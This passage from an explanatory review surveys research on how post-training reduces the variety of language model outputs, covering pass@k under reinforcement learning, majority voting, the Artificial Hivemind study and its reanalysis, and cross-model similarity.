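| IFEval (instructions with checkable rules) | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.154 | 0.155 | 91% |
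| MATH algebra | 0.146 | 0.119 | 0.057 | 0.057 | 70% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 | 0.135 | 0.078 | 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 0.291 | 0.196 | 0.069 | 0.058 | 62% |
| MATH geometry | 0.198 | 0.145 | 0.101 | 0.087 | 60% |
| HumanEval | 0.411 | 0.123 | 0.093 | 0.091 | 10% |

On five of the six tasks, most of the loss came from narrowing among correct answers. The paper's text gives somewhat different shares, with 83% for IFEval, 57% to 64% for the maths tasks and less than 10% for HumanEval. Its 38% for MBPP is close to the share that came from removing errors, so the text may have swapped the two shares.

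The evidence is weakest on HumanEval, where the paper reports the base model's accuracy as 1.6% in one table and 18% in another. Either figure leaves few correct programs to compare. On all six tasks, the score for correct answers includes only problems with at least two correct answers, so the base model's score comes disproportionately from easier problems. If easier problems allow fewer different solutions, the comparison understates how much post-training narrowed the correct answers.

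The base model's correct solutions on GSM8K weren't very varied to begin with. Their Vendi score was 1.7, compared with 1.3 for Think's. The base model's stories varied much more, scoring 6.9, while both final models' stories scored 2.6. However, a program can't separate good stories from bad ones, so quality-gated comparisons such as that of Shypula and colleagues matter for open-ended tasks.

### Gains from majority voting

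One practical use of repeated draws is majority voting, which takes the most common final answer among several attempts. On GSM8K, a vote over 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy from 56.0% to 80.4%. The RL-Zero models gained 22 to 26 percentage points, but Think gained only 0.4.

Karouzos and colleagues attribute Think's small gain from voting to its nearly identical answers. But Think was already right 93% of the time, and no model found a correct answer to more than 97% of the problems in 16 attempts. Voting could therefore have added about four points at most, so much of the difference between Think's gain and the base model's comes from their different starting accuracies.

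A fairer comparison uses two models with equal accuracy. On MATH algebra, RL-Zero-Math and the Think model without reasoning both scored about 49%. Voting raised RL-Zero-Math's score by about 15 points and Think's by 7. RL-Zero-Math's correct answers were twice as varied as Think's.

A vote is more likely to pick the correct answer when the model's wrong answers differ from each other. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time. The correct answer nearly always wins if the errors are spread evenly over 12 wrong answers, because each gets only 5% of the draws, but it usually loses if the errors are all the same answer. Varied correct solutions don't help the vote directly, because they all count towards the same final answer, but models that produce them may also tend to make varied errors.

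The second situation seems to have occurred on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. Voting lowered accuracy for every model, including the base model, which fell from 10.0% to 8.6%. But voting can still help when the diversity score is low. On CRUXEval, the final Think model had lost 62% of the base model's diversity but still gained almost 14 points from voting.

### Larger models and story writing

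Olmo 3's results come from models of a single size. The "Once upon a time" comparison in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* covers public Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and public Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion. Another language model gave each story one-word labels for eight features, including its main character, location and genre, and the researchers averaged the entropy of those labels.

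Larger base models wrote more varied stories, but larger instruction-tuned models wrote less varied ones, so the gap widened with size. *NoveltyBench* had already reported the decline for tuned models with ordinary prompts. The decline also appeared when the models brainstormed first, and when Qwen models wrote several stories in one reply. When Llama models did the same, variety stayed roughly constant with size.

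The researchers suggest that larger models fit the narrow post-training data more closely. In their own experiments, models that assigned a higher probability to held-out post-training examples wrote less varied stories, and training on more examples also reduced variety. These results support the explanation, but the comparison of public models is less controlled. Each pair shares the same pretraining, but a developer may post-train different sizes differently.

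The pattern was weaker when the researchers trained their own models of 0.6, 1 and 2.5 billion parameters. The base models' entropy rose with size, from 8.24 to 8.47 to 8.56. After standard SFT, it was 6.86, 6.64 and 6.88. SFT lowered entropy more in the two larger models than in the smallest, but the largest tuned model's outputs were still about as varied as the smallest's.

The trend doesn't hold for every task or recipe either. In the games that West and Potts tested, all three Tülu models did better at 70B than at 8B, while Llama 3.1 Instruct did worse. When generating single random integers, every 70B model, including the base model, produced a less even distribution than its 8B counterpart.

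### Why studies blame different stages

Karouzos and colleagues cite earlier work that found the steepest loss of diversity at direct preference optimization (DPO) for stories, at the reward-based stage for creative tasks, and at supervised fine-tuning (SFT) for reasoning. In their own results, most of the loss occurred at SFT in one line of models, while the other line had a large further loss at DPO.

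The studies disagree partly because their comparisons start at different training stages. Kirk and colleagues measured changes from an SFT model, so they could only find diversity lost after SFT. Later stages also have less diversity to remove when earlier stages have already reduced it, as with DPO in the Think line.

That doesn't fully explain the difference between Think and Instruct, because DPO removed about a tenth of what Think had left and more than a third of what Instruct had left. The DPO data also differed, since Instruct's included multi-turn conversations and preference pairs judged by a GPT model. Separating the two explanations would require training both models on the same pairs.

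Which training stage lowers the score most can also depend on the task, even with identical models. In hide-and-seek, Tülu's SFT stage lowered the score by 52 points at 8B and 45 at 70B, while DPO lowered it by 32 and 36. In rock-paper-scissors, SFT lowered it by only 4 and 6 points, and DPO by 10 and 13. The final reinforcement learning stage changed the score by about 5 points or less in all four cases.

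The breadth of the SFT data is probably another cause. The Olmo 3 lines can't isolate its effect, but *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* tests it more directly by fine-tuning 2.5-billion-parameter models on sets of about 200,000 short stories covering 5, 14 or 48 topics. With standard SFT, the variety of topics in the models' own stories increased with the variety in the training set.

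Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, studied the number of sources and found that fine-tuning on model-written text from diverse sources can preserve more of the breadth of a model's outputs. SFT can therefore be the most damaging stage in one recipe and fairly mild in another. These two experiments varied only the fine-tuning examples, so they don't show whether broader preference data would similarly reduce the loss of breadth from DPO or RLHF.

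## How much of the lost variety was worth keeping

A base model's varied answers include programs that crash, incoherent stories and off-topic replies, and losing those does no harm. Karouzos and colleagues found that removing errors explains less than half of the drop in variety on most tasks where a program can check the answers. How much it explains is harder to measure for open-ended requests, which have no single correct answer.

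### More good programs, with more repeats among them

Shypula and colleagues tested the objection by counting variety only among working programs and weighting stories by quality. Each programming task describes an input, such as a list of items with four numbers each, and lets the model decide what to compute from it. The researchers drew 32 programs per task from base, SFT, DPO and RL versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, using three prompt formats. They also collected stories for 100 writing prompts and had GPT-4.1 mini rate the stories.

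The table gives each difference as Cohen's d, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. A positive number means the second model in the pair scored higher, and 0.8 counts as large. "Preference-tuned" combines the DPO and RL models.

| Comparison | Programs, quality ignored | Programs, only valid ones counted | Stories, quality ignored | Stories, weighted by quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
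| Base to preference-tuned | −2.29 | 1.29 | −4.58 | 1.53 |
| SFT to preference-tuned | −1.86 | 0.77 | −2.39 | 1.54 |
| SFT to RL | −2.29 | 2.49 | −4.67 | 2.76 |

Tuning lowers diversity when the measure includes bad answers and raises it when the measure excludes them. On programs, most of the gain in diversity over SFT came from the RL models. DPO's advantage over SFT, 0.39, was not statistically significant.

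Suppose 12 of an SFT model's 32 programs work and do 9 different things, while 28 of an RL model's 32 programs work and do 14 different things. If the score is the number of different things the working programs do, divided by all 32 programs, the RL model scores higher (14/32 against 9/32), even though half of its working programs are repeats, compared with a quarter of the SFT model's. Shypula and colleagues found this pattern. Among working programs, their RL models were much less varied than their SFT models, with an effect size of −3.12.

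The RL models did lose variety among acceptable programs, but they made up for it by producing more of them. That suits someone who asks for 32 programs and uses whatever works. Someone who can test programs automatically might do better by drawing more samples from the SFT model. In the example, about 75 draws would give 28 working programs, which could well do more than 14 different things. The study fixed the number of draws at 32, so it didn't test this. Its standard for an acceptable program is also low, since one that just returns the first number in its input would pass.

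The score for a pair of stories is the product of their two quality ratings and the distance between them, so better writing can raise the score even as the stories become more alike. Two stories with quality ratings of 0.3 and a distance of 0.8 score 0.07, while two with ratings of 0.8 and a distance of 0.3 score 0.19. The comparison restricted to acceptable answers covers only programs, so it doesn't show how alike the good stories were.

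### One long answer in place of several short ones

A model's answers may also resemble each other because each one contains more. If asked a disputed yes-or-no question five times, a base model might answer yes three times and no twice, while a chat model sets out both sides every time. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) argues that this accounts for much of the apparent loss of variety. The paper distinguishes distributional pluralism, a range of views across many answers, from Overton pluralism, a range of views within one answer.

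One study compared Llama 2 7B with its chat version on 434 yes-or-no questions about controversial topics and 50 open questions from people seeking information or advice. Each model answered every question five times at temperature 0.5. The overlap in words between a model's answers rose from 0.17 in the base model to 0.36 in the chat model on the controversial questions, and from 0.11 to 0.34 on the open ones. But the chat model's answers were also about 11 times as long on the controversial questions and nearly 4 times as long on the open ones. GPT-4 rated them more helpful too, with the average score out of 5 rising from 2.21 to 4.78 on the controversial questions and from 3.08 to 4.94 on the open ones.

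To find out whether the chat model had lost anything useful, the researchers had GPT-4 rate how helpful each base model answer was and how fully the chat model's answer covered its information. On the open questions, base answers that added a lot of new information tended to be unhelpful, and the helpful ones mostly contained little that the chat answer lacked. On the controversial questions, the base model mostly answered yes or no, while the chat model gave both sides much more often and was more consistent across answers.

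A second experiment tested whether the base model could write the chat model's answers without fine-tuning. The prompt included examples of the chat model's replies and a summary of the reply to imitate. On the open questions, the closest of five base answers had a word overlap of 0.33 with the chat answer, almost the same as the 0.34 among the chat model's own answers. On the controversial questions, the figures were 0.31 and 0.36. These results show that the base model can write such an answer when a summary supplies the content, but not how often it would produce that content without the summary.

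Lake and colleagues tested only question answering, on models of up to 7 billion parameters. Their argument is weakest for fiction, which they didn't test, because a story can't contain five alternative plots the way an essay can contain two opinions. Five samples at temperature 0.5 would also miss most of the base model's rarer answers. GPT-4 judged whether one answer covered another, and a much longer answer passes that test more easily.

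A chat answer that gives both sides of a dispute, like a list of answers, doesn't show how often each view came up in the base model's separate answers. Someone who wants to understand the dispute loses little by this, but a researcher who samples the model repeatedly to estimate how opinion divides needs those frequencies.

### Pass@k and its estimator

In maths and programming, a checker can pick out one good attempt from hundreds of bad ones, so a base model's failures cost only computing time. The loss that matters is a rare correct solution that post-training makes rarer still. Researchers look for this loss with pass@k. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

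pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Nobody knows p, so researchers draw n attempts, with n at least as large as k, and count the number c that are correct. The standard unbiased estimate is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no correct one. With four attempts, one of them correct, and k = 2, three of the six possible pairs miss the correct attempt, so the estimate is 0.5. Putting the observed success rate of 1/4 into the first formula would give 0.44, and that shortcut comes out too low on average. If fewer than k attempts are wrong, every group contains a correct one and the estimate is 1. A benchmark score is the average over all problems.

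A model with higher accuracy on single attempts can still solve fewer problems when each model gets many attempts per problem (large k). For example, suppose a base model solves each of ten problems 10% of the time, while a tuned model solves four of them 90% of the time and the other six never. The tuned model averages 36% on single attempts, compared with 10% for the base model. With enough attempts, though, the base model will probably solve all ten, while the tuned model can solve at most four.

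| k | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 36% |
| 4 | 34% | 40% |
| 5 | 41% | 40% |
| 16 | 81% | 40% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 40% |

The tuned model is much better for a user who reads one answer, and worse for anyone who can check five or more. But a low pass@k at large k doesn't prove that the model has lost the ability to solve a problem. If the tuned model solved each of the other six problems in 0.1% of attempts, its pass@256 would be only 54%.

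### Base models overtake at large k

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that RLVR-trained models were ahead at small k on maths, programming and visual reasoning tests, but their base models overtook them as k reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32B base model led by about 9 percentage points at k = 128.

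The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves and tested it on 821 held-out competition problems as training went on.

| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the gain in single-attempt accuracy came in the first 150 training steps, and most of the loss in coverage came later. In a comparison of six training algorithms, however, three produced models that matched or slightly exceeded the base model's pass@256 on these problems, and all six produced models that exceeded it on MATH500, an easier test where the base model already solved 96.2% of problems.

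The base model solved 23 of the 30 problems in the AIME 2024 competition at least once. The RLVR model solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. In a sample of coding problems, the RLVR model solved 20, including one that the base model had not. Raising the RLVR model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's recovered only a little of the lost coverage. Adding a small KL penalty (β = 0.001) did not protect coverage, since it left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower.

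Supervised fine-tuning can have the same effect. In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 0.5B on maths solutions for ten epochs. Pass@1 kept rising, while pass@4 and pass@32 peaked early and then fell. The models converged on both one line of reasoning and one final answer for each problem.

Dang and colleagues explain the pattern by how unevenly errors fall across problems. For k = 2, the average over problems is

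pass@2 = 1 − (average error rate)² − variance of the error rate

Fine-tuning lowered the average error rate but increased its variance across problems, because the model became nearly certain to succeed on some and nearly certain to fail on others. This variance has a larger effect on pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, as k grows. In another test, a 7B model was fine-tuned on a broad set of maths, science and coding solutions, and its pass@k on competition problems improved, though more slowly than its pass@1.

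### Correct answers from bad reasoning

A base model that makes hundreds of attempts will sometimes reach the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposed CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt as correct only if both the reasoning and the answer are right.

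They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by RLVR, and had an 8B reasoning model check every solution several times. With ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the RLVR model or overtook it. With the stricter measure, the RLVR model kept a clear lead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 for every k up to 1,024. Its lead was much smaller on MATH-500 and AMC23, where the base model soon solved the problems properly, and it showed no improvement on Minerva.

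Lucky answers are unlikely to explain all of the original result. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model solved, and found at least one solution with valid reasoning for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and 23 of the RLVR model's 25. They also found the crossing in programming, where passing all the tests by luck is close to impossible. The stricter measure makes the most difference on hard competitions with short numerical answers, and people checked only a small sample of AIME solutions by hand.

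### Longer and different training

Others have replied that the training recipe is to blame. Wen and colleagues cite AceReason-Nemotron, which reported higher pass@k for k up to 1,024, and ProRL, which found new reasoning patterns after prolonged training but also a loss in pass@k.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, attribute the loss to repeated training on problems the model can already solve. Training usually draws about eight attempts per problem. If one is correct, the estimated success rate is 1/8, which implies a pass@256 of almost exactly 1. Further training on that problem can hardly raise its pass@256, but it continues to concentrate the model's output on the solutions it already produces most often. Between epochs 5 and 20 of one run, pass@1 rose from 37.3% to 37.7% while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

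When Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts, its pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. Those updates can only make wrong attempts less likely. As with DPO, making a common answer less likely spreads probability over the alternatives, so part of this gain may come from a wider search rather than new skill. In ordinary training, they also saw some problems go from no success in 256 attempts to at least one, while more went from at least one success to none. Some of these changes are due to chance, because a model with a 0.2% success rate on a problem will fail all 256 attempts about 60% of the time.

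*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports higher pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek base models. Before reinforcement learning, its method adds teacher guidance on problems at or beyond the model's limit. The result fits the original claim better than the paper's title suggests, because Yue and colleagues had already found that imitating a stronger model's solutions raises coverage above the base model's.

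### The dispute in late 2026

*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 released RL models with the reasoning models they started from, using eight attempts per problem. It measured "reach", the score gained on problems that only the RL model solved minus the score lost on problems that only the starting model solved. The subtraction corrects for problems that only one model solved by luck. Reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four physics and maths sets. The rest of the improvement came from finishing within the token limit and from being right more often. For a later version of ProRL, tested at the token limit used in its training, the whole gain on physics came from finishing within that limit. But eight attempts can't show what happens with 256, and most of these starting models had already learned from stronger ones.

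Smaller tests give similar results. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a model got 29 school maths problems wrong before RL and right after it, but the base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that a base model solved 20 of 30 problems within 64 attempts and its RL version solved 19, a difference too small to show a loss.

A controlled experiment by Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (November 2026), suggests why long runs might succeed where short ones fail. They trained tiny models on puzzles in which a familiar tool sometimes stops working and the player should switch to another. When the switch appeared in at most 1 of 232 relevant decisions in the training games, none of 90 RL runs learned it, and RL made it even rarer. With four or eight times as much training, 15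 of 20 runs at the 1-in-232 level learned it. A run had an even chance of success when about 35 of its groups of attempts were expected to contain a winning switch. An action that RL seems unable to discover may therefore just need more training, if the model already tries it occasionally.

Researchers still describe the question as open, for example in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), but the results conflict less than the papers' titles do. Ordinary RLVR mostly makes a model more reliable at finding solutions it could already find, and long training on solved problems can make it lose some rare solutions. Better choices of problems, more training or outside help can reduce or reverse that loss. The largest models in the tests by Yue, Wen, Yang and their colleagues had 32 billion parameters, so this conclusion may not apply to the much larger training runs behind current commercial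 models.

Part of the disagreement is about what "can solve" means. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines a model's capability boundary as the problems it would solve at least once with unlimited attempts. Taken literally, that includes every problem with a finite written answer, because softmax gives every token some probability. A practical test therefore needs a minimum probability of success. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) proposes reporting the share of problems that a model solves with at least a given probability. In the ten-problem example, the base model solves all ten at a threshold of 5% and none at 50%, while the tuned model solves four at both.

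### The right variety for the task

When a user asks for ten solutions to an equation, different methods are useful, but different final answers mostly aren't. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* that no single measure of variety suits every request. They sort prompts into eight categories and specify which differences a user would find meaningful in each.

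In one arithmetic example from Jain and colleagues, the task is to find how many divisors 196 has. Every answer should be 9, but one response could list the divisors and another could factorise 196 as 2² × 7² and multiply 3 by 3. In fiction, differences in plot, genre, setting or point of view matter, while renaming the same characters adds little. On a question of contested values, such as whether a city should close its centre to cars, responses should present different views but the same facts, such as the number of road accidents. Jain and colleagues warn that a model pushed to vary everything could misrepresent historical events.

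They tested the scheme on 105 pairs of GPT-4o answers, with 22 people judging whether the answers in each pair differed meaningfully. Half of the judges saw the definition for the task's category and half did not, and the two groups largely agreed. Judgments from language models given the category definitions correlated at 0.90 to 0.94 with those of the people who had not seen the definitions, compared with 0.78 for embedding distance and 0.60 for the *NoveltyBench* classifier.

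The advantage was less clear for creative writing, where the three language models scored 0.67, 0.74 and 0.87 and embedding distance scored 0.79. The study left out problems like the one about divisors because the judges lacked mathematical training. Jain and colleagues also suggest that the supposed trade-off between diversity and quality may come from using the same measures for every task. That is plausible for arithmetic, since a score that rewards different final answers will rise whenever a model makes more mistakes.

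Under their scheme, answers to a question about contested values should express different views, but the chat models that Lake and colleagues studied tended to put both views into one answer. A single reply that covers both sides is better for someone who asks once about the city centre, while someone simulating a public consultation needs separate replies that disagree.

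## Whether different models give the same answers

Asking models from several companies helps to get different answers only if the models favour different ones. If three models each name California 95% of the time when asked for a US state, asking all three will produce only California about 86% of the time, the same as asking one of them three times. But if one model almost always names California and another almost always names Texas, asking each once will usually produce two different answers.

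### The Artificial Hivemind study

The best-known evidence that different models' answers overlap is *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), which won a Best Paper Award at the NeurIPS machine learning conference (University of Washington Allen School, 2026). The paper uses Infinity-Chat, a dataset of about 26,000 queries with many acceptable answers, such as requests for stories or ideas. The queries come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The researchers kept short, harmless English requests to GPT-4 models and used GPT-4o to help select and sort them.

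In the main comparison, 25 models each answered every test query 50 times. For 79% of the sets of answers that one model gave to one query, the average embedding similarity was above 0.8. To look for overlap between models, the researchers pooled all 1,250 answers to a query, found the 50 that were most alike, and counted how many models had written them. If every model had its own distinctive answer, all 50 would come from one model. On average they came from about eight models, and for some queries from more than ten.

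The main example was a request for a metaphor involving time. On a two-dimensional map of the embeddings, the 25 models' answers seemed to form two clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

The study also collected 31,250 human judgements, 25 for each answer or pair of answers. Scores from reward models, and from language models acting as judges, matched the average human rating less well when people found the answers similarly good or disagreed about them. Jiang and colleagues argue that training with reward models may therefore lead a model to favour one of several answers that people like equally. With a small KL penalty, even a slight error in the scores could have that effect. However, the weaker match may be partly statistical, because correlations usually fall when the range of ratings narrows, even if the scores are just as accurate.

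### One dominant metaphor and many rare ones

For their September 2026 reanalysis, Schaeffer and colleagues labelled the time metaphors in new answers from 15 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models, and labelled answers from 43 of the original study's models in the same way. River appeared in 80.5% of the new answers, sculptor in 18.4%, pickpocket in 16.4% and weaver in 13.6%. Some answers contained several metaphors. In the original study's answers, river appeared in 90.2% and weaving in 3.3%.

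The answers therefore have one dominant metaphor and many rare ones. The two clusters came partly from the map, since maps of this kind kept only 25% to 41% of the variation in the new embeddings. Three clustering methods applied to the full embeddings all found more than two groups.

The models' favourite answers are just as alike after this correction. Among the new answers that gave a single metaphor, 85% used a river. If five models each used a river at that rate, asking each once would produce five rivers in about 44% of cases. But time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics Schaeffer and colleagues tested, so models probably overlap less on subjects such as love or travel.

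They also questioned the similarity scores, because 20% to 32% of answer pairs that respond to the same prompt with different ideas still score above 0.8. In the original study, 61.2% of pairs from the same model scored above 0.8 with min-p sampling. That is two to three times the share, so some real repetition remains after the correction. Because these pairs come from the same model, the result is evidence that models repeat themselves, but it is little evidence about whether different models agree.

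The count of eight models is more relevant to agreement, but it also lacks a comparison, because nobody knows what the count would be for 25 people who had each answered 50 times. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that if the answers didn't depend on which model wrote them, 50 answers would come from about 22 of the 25 models. Eight lies between that and complete separation by model.

### Whether prompting is enough

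The original paper concluded that the problem had to be solved in training, because most of the repetition remained with min-p sampling. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that the failure of one sampler, whose benefit for diversity is disputed, is weak evidence about other methods. They tried five rewordings of the metaphor prompt, and each increased variety in most comparisons.

The most effective prompt told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. The researchers measured roughly how many independent directions the answers' embeddings varied in. With this prompt, the number rose on average from 17.4 to 28.9 within a single model, and from 43.7 to 120.2 for all the models' answers together. It rose only from 6.5 to 8.1 for the differences between the models' average answers, and mean pairwise distance showed no such increase. The prompt seems to have widened each model's range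 more than it moved the models apart.

The results are less impressive when measured by the labels than by the embeddings. With the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that could be sorted by idea. But the share of answers that couldn't be sorted rose from 20% to around 40%, and the effective number of ideas did not change significantly. The researchers didn't test whether the reworded prompts produced good metaphors.

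Jiang and colleagues revised their paper in October 2026. They now describe two visually prominent regions, acknowledge that answers to unrelated prompts are not a matched baseline, and present training as one important part of a solution. These changes bring the paper closer to the reanalysis, which it doesn't cite. They do not appear to have published a separate reply.

### Are models more alike than people?

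*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) compares models with people who answered the same questions, which neither paper above does. It uses 390 prompts in 13 languages from OpenAssistant, a dataset written by volunteers. Each prompt had about three human answers, and the researchers added 50 from each of 23 open-weight models.

| Source of the two answers | Average similarity |
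|---|---|
| Same model, sampled twice | 0.857 |
| Two different models | 0.750 |
| Two different people | 0.657 |

On this scale, answers from different models are about halfway in variety between repeated answers from one model and answers from different people. Models were more alike than people in 12 of the 13 languages. The exception was Basque, which the models handled relatively poorly. Of the 253 pairs of models, only eight were less alike than two people, and all eight included a very small model that often wrote incoherent text outside English.

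The models' answers were about four times as long as the human ones, which could affect their similarity. When Davey and colleagues cut every answer to 500 characters, the gap in similarity between one model's repeated answers and different people's answers barely changed. They did not repeat the comparison between different models with shortened answers or with another embedding model, so the 0.750 for different models is less certain than the 0.857 for one model's repeated answers.

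Stories show the same pattern. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Hatzel, 2026) compared stories by 10 models with human stories from a Reddit writing forum, using human and automatic judgements of narrative similarity. The models' stories were consistently more alike than the human ones. The most advanced models in particular tended towards a generic story, so their stories resembled individual human stories but varied less as a group. This suggests that a single model's story can look like ordinary human writing, and that the sameness is noticeable only when reading many of them together.

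### Similar content in different forms

Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, separated content from form. They collected at least 30 answers from each of 18 models to 279 Infinity-Chat prompts and applied 25 measures. For each one, they compared the distance between answers from different models with two reference points:

N = (D_random − D_different) / (D_random − D_same)

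D_same is the average distance between answers to one prompt from the same model, and D_different is the average distance between answers to one prompt from different models. D_random is the distance between answers picked at random across all prompts and models. N is 1 if answers from different models are as close together as answers from the same model, and 0 if they are as far apart as answers picked at random.

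| Measure | Same model | Different models | Random pairs | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding of the whole answer | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 | 0.905 |
| Sentence-by-sentence content | 0.263 | 0.321 | 0.559 | 0.805 |
| Shared word sequences (BLEU) | 0.837 | 0.939 | 0.992 | 0.341 |
| Use of headers | 0.080 | 0.404 | 0.507 | 0.242 |
| Type of closing | 0.100 | 0.304 | 0.327 | 0.101 |

Qiu and colleagues conclude that different models give similar answers in different words. Each model formats and ends its answers in recognisable ways, but the content varies much less between models. Switching models may therefore make answers look more different than they are.

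The 0.905 for embeddings should be read with caution, because most random pairs answer different prompts, which makes D_random very large and pushes N towards 1. The comparison with unrelated prompts made the original Hivemind result look stronger in much the same way. In the raw figures, the embedding distance between models is 74% larger than the distance within a model. On 90 pairs of answers, human ratings of similarity in meaning also correlated less with embedding similarity (0.42) than with the sentence-by-sentence measure (0.61).

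Whether models appear to be growing more alike over time also depends on the measure. Qiu and colleagues compared models released by five developers in 2024, 2025 and 2026. Newer models repeated themselves more on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, but different models became less alike on 14 of 21. The embedding distance between models fell by 10%, while the distance between their sentences rose by 9.6%. Model sizes and designs differed across years, so these changes don't have a single clear cause.

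Post-training seems to make different models' answers more similar in content. The embedding distance between Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 at matching stages fell from 0.252 after SFT to 0.172 after DPO and 0.164 after reinforcement learning. The models also became more alike on the sentence and wording measures. Both families come from the Allen Institute for AI, so shared data or methods may explain some of this convergence. Models from rival companies may not converge as much.

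### The range of facts

Overlap also matters for factual questions, because a user may want more than the best-known facts. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) measured the range of claims that 27 models make about 155 topics, including nuclear weapons, the Berlin Wall and K-pop.

The researchers put each topic into 200 prompt templates, such as a request for an essay, and collected 1.7 million answers. A language model broke these into about 70 million separate claims, and a second program grouped claims as having the same meaning if each implied the other. A model's score on a topic is the effective number of different claims. Before comparing scores, they reduced the samples so that each covered about the same share of its source's full range of claims. Comparing samples of equal size instead would understate the variety of sources with many rare claims.

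Every model scored below a basic web search, which used up to 40 pages that Google returned for the topic's name. The search averaged 3,110 effective claims, 18.7% more than the best model, GPT-5, which averaged 2,621. GPT-5 was therefore about 16% less varied than the search. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) reverses the comparison and describes GPT-5 as at least 18.7% less varied. The true gap may be larger than these averages show, because the sample of search pages was often too small to reach the coverage used for the models.

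Giving models web pages to draw on raised their variety by about 657 effective claims, from a baseline of 940. Small models produced about 219 more effective claims than medium-sized ones, and large models about 186 fewer. Wright and colleagues suggest that larger models memorise more and so fall back on the same material, but they didn't test this. They also didn't check whether the claims were true, so some of the small models' extra variety could be errors.

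When asked about the same topic in 200 ways, newer models made more varied claims than older ones in every family except Qwen, with the largest gains in Gemma 3 and GPT-5. Qiu and colleagues found that newer models repeat themselves more, but they sent the same prompt many times and covered different models and years. Both findings can hold because a model can become more predictable on each prompt and still respond more differently to different prompts. Kirk and colleagues call these two kinds of variety per-input and cross-input diversity.

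The scores describe each model separately, so they don't show how many of GPT-5's claims Gemma would also make. One result suggests that the models share a gap. For topics tied to particular countries, their claims reflected English Wikipedia more than the local-language version in five of eight countries, and never significantly less. The prompts were in English, but a user who asked several of these models in English would probably still miss some of the information in local sources.

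### Pooling answers and choosing between models

A panel of models is also less useful for catching errors if its members make the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Garg, 2025) covers more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two wrong answers picked at random would match a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. A shared wrong answer can therefore win a majority vote across models, just as it can in a vote among one model's answers.

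Models differ in which open questions they answer with the most variety. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, asked 18 open models to list as many valid answers as they could, rather than drawing each answer independently, and scored 50 answers per prompt. Their measure, diversity coverage, adds up the quality scores of the different answers and divides the total by the highest possible total. With quality scored out of 10, 25 different answers of quality 8 would earn 200 of a possible 500 points, or 40%.

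No model was best on every prompt from real conversations. For 30% of the prompts, no model beat all the others by at least 5%. The best model overall was OLMo 2 1B, one of the smallest, which gave many different answers of fairly low quality.

| Way of choosing the model | Diversity coverage |
|---|---|
| Random model for each prompt | 18.1% |
| Best single model for all prompts | 23.8% |
| Trained router | 26.3% |
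| Best model for each prompt, chosen afterwards | 33.0% |

The router is a set of small classifiers that predict, from the prompt alone, which model will do best. It gained 2.5 percentage points over the best single model, about a quarter of the gain from always picking the highest-scoring model for each prompt. That target is optimistic because the pick is made after seeing all 18 scores, so it benefits from models that happened to do well on one set of samples.

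The same router scored 39.3% on a separate set of hand-picked prompts. The single model that had done best on the training prompts scored 38.6%, and the difference was not statistically significant. A version of the router that represented prompts differently scored 40.7%, a small but statistically significant gain. A router trained on one kind of request may therefore help little with another.

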